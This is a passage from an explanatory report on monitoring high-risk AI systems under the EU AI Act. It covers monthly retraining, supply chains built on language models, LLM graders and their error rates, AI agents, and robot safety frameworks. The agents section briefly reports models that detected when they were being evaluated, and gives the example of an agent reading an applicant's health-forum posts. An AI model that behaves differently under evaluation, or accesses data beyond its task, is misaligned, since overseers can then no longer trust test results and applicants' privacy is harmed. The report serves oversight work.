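| The retailer uses the tool for all its vacancies | Unclear |
| The retailer retrains the tool on the latest 12 months of applications | Unclear, unless the provider planned for it |
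| The retailer lowers the shortlist cut-off on the tool's settings page | Unclear |
| The vendor replaces the underlying language model | Depends on whether the original assessment anticipated it |

Providers can avoid many new assessments by planning for a wide range of changes at the start. The instructions for use must list the planned changes, so customers can at least see how wide the range is. In June 2026 the European Commission was still preparing guidelines on which changes require a new assessment.

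#### A bank that retrains its model every month

Suppose the software company's assessment allows monthly retraining on recent loans and sets two limits. Each new version must give a higher score to the borrower who repaid than to the one who defaulted in at least 75% of such pairs. Its approval gap on a fixed set of test applications must not exceed five percentage points.

| Version | Correctly ranked pairs | Approval gap | Within the limits? |
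|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 78% | 3.0 points | Yes |
| January | 78% | 3.4 points | Yes |
| February | 79% | 4.1 points | Yes |
| March | 80% | 5.6 points | No |

The March version is the most accurate, but the company did not plan for a gap that large. Releasing it would be a substantial modification if the gap also affects compliance with the Act's requirements, such as those on bias in data. The limits must apply to the size of the gap, not to its growth since the previous version, because a gap allowed to grow by half a point a month could rise from three points to nine within a year.

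If the bank retrains the model itself and the change is substantial, the bank legally becomes the provider. It must then assess the system and run the post-market monitoring. The software company must still help, and Osborne Clarke's text of the amended Act lists what that help includes where relevant: technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing.

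Retraining can also reinforce old mistakes. If the January version wrongly refuses seasonal workers, they produce no repayment records, so the February version can't learn that they repay. The Act requires providers to reduce such feedback loops as far as possible in systems that continue to learn. Approving a small random sample of applicants below the cut-off would help here too.

Monthly retraining also weakens several monitoring methods. By the time the bank knows which of January's borrowers defaulted within 12 months, it has replaced the model 12 times. A betting test of the overall default rate remains valid whichever version approved each loan, but an alarm may concern a version the bank no longer uses. An auditor who resubmits old applications will get different scores even if nobody has done anything wrong. Cryptographic proofs and hardware attestations need a new commitment or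 hash for every version.

#### Deciding whether it is still the same system

In *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, Ferrario (2026) proposes a test for whether an updated system is still the one that was assessed. The updated system must have the same function, the same requirements for working properly, and the same overall level of performance against those requirements. In Ferrario's example, the provider of a hospital triage system retrains it overnight for about a month and adds fairness constraints and a new kind of explanation. Its accuracy stays stable, but the requirements have changed, so under this test it is a new system unless the provider had planned for the changes.

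Ferrario suggests measuring the overall level by combining accuracy, safety, fairness and other qualities into one indicator with a few broad grades. Small dips would then not force a new assessment. However, an improvement in one quality can hide a decline in another. If the bank's indicator were the percentage of correctly ranked pairs minus the approval gap, the original would score 75.0 and the March version 74.4, although the gap had nearly doubled. A combined indicator therefore needs a separate limit for each quality that protects people's rights.

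The same test can compare two copies of a system in use at the same time. If ten banks buy the credit score and each retrains its own copy, a year later they may have ten quite different models under one name. When one bank finds a fault, the supervisor has to decide whether the other nine must act. Ferrario finds no criterion for this in the AI Act, and argues that providers can't realistically foresee every permissible change, especially with generative AI. The proposed test is a conceptual framework that nobody has yet validated as a compliance procedure.

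### Systems built from several companies' parts

Suppose a software firm builds a hiring tool on another company's language model. The tool sends the model a job description and a batch of CVs, and the model returns a ranked shortlist with reasons. The software firm is the provider of a high-risk system, and the employer is the deployer. None of them sees everything:

| Party | Prompts | Model updates | Outcomes |
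|---|---|---|---|
| Model company | Receives them, but may not know that they concern hiring | Decides on them | Doesn't see them |
| Software firm | Writes them, but typically can't see the model company's logs | Knows only if someone tells it | Sees shortlists, but not who gets hired unless employers share this |
| Employer | Sees the CVs, but usually not the full prompt | Rarely knows | Sees who gets interviewed and hired |
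| Applicant | Doesn't see them | Doesn't know | Sees one decision |

If the model company's update on 1 March reduced the share of women on shortlists from 45% to 36%, the employer could notice the drop but wouldn't know about the update, and the model company wouldn't know that the shortlists had changed.

Article 25 requires the software firm and its supplier to make a written agreement specifying the information, technical access and other help the firm needs to comply with the Act. The July 2026 amendment added AI models to the list of covered supplies. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not.

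The Act doesn't say which information this includes. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, suggests that suppliers could share:

- significant changes to the model, and newly discovered risks or weaknesses
- relevant logs, if the software firm suspects a risk or needs them for monitoring
- serious incidents in other products that use the same model

The last item would be especially useful, because the software firm has no other reliable way to learn of such incidents. But the Act's article on serious incidents does not require suppliers to help investigate, so the written agreement has to cover this.

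Many firms use a model through a cloud service and have no contract with the company that made it. Schnurr recommends passing information along the existing contracts, from the model company to the cloud service and then to the software firm, and limiting the legal duty to suppliers with a direct contract for the high-risk system. This is practical, but a warning could fail to reach the software firm if the model company has no duty to inform the cloud service. Schnurr's paper is part of a series by the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a think tank, with support or input from members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, some of which would benefit from narrower duties.

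If the software firm turns a finished general-purpose system, such as a chat assistant, into a hiring tool, the system's original provider has a separate duty to supply the same kinds of help as when a bank becomes the provider of its credit score. The original provider can avoid this duty by clearly stating that customers may not turn its product into a high-risk system.

The software firm can also check for updates itself. It could send the same 200 invented CVs to the model every day and count how many move on or off the shortlist. If about four move on a normal day and 31 move on 1 March, the model has probably changed. The firm needs the normal figure because an unchanged language model can give different answers to the same prompt.

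#### Faults that appear only in combination

Systems can also fail in combination even when each one works as planned. In Schnurr's example, a hospital uses one system to estimate patients' risk before surgery and another to raise an alarm if they deteriorate afterwards. The alarm is more sensitive for patients whom the first system rates as high-risk.

Suppose the first provider retrains its system on newer data, as its assessment allows, and the system now rates 120 in every 1,000 patients as high-risk instead of 200. The other 80 now get a less sensitive alarm, even though the alarm system hasn't changed. The first provider's monitoring may show better predictions, while the second provider sees more missed emergencies without knowing why. Only the hospital can easily link the missed emergencies to the retraining, so it should test the whole chain after any update.

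Supervision can also be divided. Under the July 2026 amendment, the EU's AI Office normally supervises the hiring tool if the model company and the software firm belong to the same corporate group, but a national authority still supervises an outside employer that uses it.

### Text with no single correct answer

Suppose the bank uses a language model to write the 9,000 letters a month that explain its refusals. Two letters can use different words and emphasise different reasons and both be right, so the bank has no single correct letter to compare them with. It can instead check things such as whether a letter names the factor that lowered the score most, whether it invents facts, and whether an applicant would understand it. Ordinary software can check the first against the log, but the other two require judgment.

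Reading every letter would be expensive, so the bank could use a second language model as a grader. The grader receives the letter, the applicant's file and written criteria, and returns a pass or a fail. Participants in NIST's workshops asked how such graders should work with human reviewers, and Rao and colleagues do not answer the question.

#### Measuring the grader's mistakes

The bank can measure the grader's mistakes by having staff grade some of the same letters. Suppose they grade 400:

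| | Bad letters, according to staff | Good letters, according to staff |
|---|---|---|
| Grader fails the letter | 32 | 18 |
| Grader passes the letter | 8 | 342 |
| Total | 40 | 360 |

The grader detects 80% of bad letters and wrongly fails 5% of good ones. If it fails 900 of the next month's 9,000 letters, or 10%, the true share of bad letters is approximately:

(10% − 5%) / (80% − 5%) = 6.7%

That is about 600 letters. The grader has caught 480 of them, missed 120 and wrongly failed 420 good ones. The estimate is rough because the detection rate was measured on only 40 bad letters and could be anywhere from about 65% to 90%.

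The calculation also assumes that the grader makes mistakes at the same rates as before. An update to either model can change those rates, so staff have to grade a fresh sample after each update. The bank should also avoid using the same model to write and grade the letters, because it might misread the file in the same way both times.

Staff may disagree with each other too. Suppose two loan officers grade 100 letters, each fails ten, and they agree on 90. This sounds good, but they would agree on 82 by chance alone (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82). A common measure of agreement, Cohen's kappa, corrects for this:

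(0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

A kappa of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and 0 would mean no more agreement than chance. Because the kappa here is 0.44, the bank should clarify its criteria before it blames the grader for disagreeing with either officer.

### AI agents

An AI agent carries out a task in several steps and chooses many of them itself. A bank's agent might request missing documents, search the web for an applicant's employer and email a decision. The bank has to monitor these actions as well as the result. The agent could read the applicant's posts on a health forum and still reach the right decision, so checking only the decision would not reveal that it had read them.

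The risk of a mistake also grows with the number of steps in a task. An agent with an independent 1% chance of a mistake at each of 20 steps makes at least one mistake in about 18% of cases (1 − 0.99²⁰).

Some actions are easier to judge than text. The bank can list the websites, databases and payment functions that the agent may use, and count every attempt to use anything else. The statistical tests for default rates also work on these counts, and the results arrive immediately. But some agents' logs leave out actions, which makes the counts incomplete. Rao and colleagues, citing earlier research, report that when several agents work together on different computers, communication delays make it impossible to record all their states at the same moment. Workshop participants also said that long agent tasks are costly to monitor.

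Article 25 is difficult to apply to agents. If the bank's agent uses a search engine, the search company influences the credit decision but may not know it. Schnurr considers a written agreement infeasible for services that an agent selects while it runs. CERRE (2025) observed that agents do not fit neatly into either the Act's high-risk category or its category for general-purpose models. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, draft European Commission guidelines would count connected systems and agents as high-risk if their linked actions serve a high-risk purpose. This would help with agents built for hiring or lending, but responsibility would be less clear if a general office assistant began ranking applicants when nobody had planned for it to.

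Some models have also detected when they were being evaluated, as Rao and colleagues report, which strengthens the case for evidence from live use.

### Robots

A bank can switch off a faulty credit-scoring system and process applications by hand, but a robot that stops while lifting a patient could cause an injury. In *ARC-2*, Eide and Holt (2026) propose a method for monitoring robots that accounts for the risk of stopping them. They present it as one way to meet the duty in Article 72 to evaluate continuous compliance.

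ARC-2 measures how far a robot has moved outside its certified range of behaviour. It tracks changes in the model and in the robot's abilities, task performance and surroundings. If the robot gets worse, it loses permission for some tasks. If its surroundings have gradually changed, such as through a new warehouse layout, the original certificate is no longer a suitable reference, so someone must certify the robot again or revise the conditions in which it may work.

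Four kinds of trigger lead to different responses:

| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| A collision, excessive force or a sudden exit from the permitted area | Begin a safe transition at once, or cut the power if necessary |
| An extreme decline in one ability, such as recognising people | Permit fewer tasks and test the robot again |
| Large, fast and related declines in several parts of the robot | Permit fewer tasks and test again, then suspend or withdraw permission if the problem continues |
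| A poor combined risk score | Monitor more often, add human oversight or permit fewer tasks |

The safe transition separates withdrawing the robot's permission from physically stopping it. Suppose a robot loses its ability to recognise people while it is moving a patient from a bed to a wheelchair:

1. It switches to a restricted mode with defined safety margins.
2. It slows down and does only what is needed to reach a safe position.
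3. It returns the patient to a supported position.
4. It asks a qualified person to take over and reports what went wrong.
5. If nobody takes over in time, it makes a controlled stop.

A collision or similar emergency can justify cutting the power at any point in this sequence.

ARC-2 bases a robot's permitted tasks on its worst confirmed performance instead of its average. A robot that averages 0.85 out of 1 but once fell to 0.20 may be more dangerous than one that always scores 0.60. A single low score could come from a broken sensor, so it counts only if it happens again or someone rules out a measurement error.

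Nobody has tested the framework, even in simulation. Eide and Holt acknowledge this, and they give no validated thresholds or false-alarm rates, which matter a great deal for a system that takes a reading every second. Suppose the size, speed and relatedness of declines each exceed their limits by chance in 1% of readings. If the three are independent, they all exceed their limits together in one reading in a million, or about 32 times a year. Real readings are not independent, so the actual number could be much higher or lower. The safe transition is a sensible design, but a hospital has no evidence yet of how often it would start unnecessarily or too late.

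Article 72 also doesn't apply directly to every robot. The AI Act leaves some products, such as vehicles and aircraft, mostly to their own safety laws. The July 2026 amendment changed the EU's machinery law as well, so the maker of a warehouse robot has to check which law governs its monitoring.

### Which methods work for which systems

In the table, "works now" means the method can run on such systems at a practical cost. "Works in part" means it misses something important or exists only as a prototype, and "not shown" means good evidence is lacking. The ratings assume that the companies involved are honest.

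| System | Logs | Statistical tests | Test queries | Zero-knowledge proofs | Trusted hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed credit score | Works now | Works now | Works now | Works now | Works now |
| Credit score retrained monthly | Works now | Works in part | Works in part | Works in part | Works in part |
| Hiring tool built on another company's language model | Works in part | Works in part | Works in part | Not shown | Works in part |
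| Language model that writes letters | Works now | Works in part | Works in part | Not shown | Works in part |
| AI agent | Works in part | Works in part | Works in part | Not shown | Works in part |
| Robot | Works in part | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |
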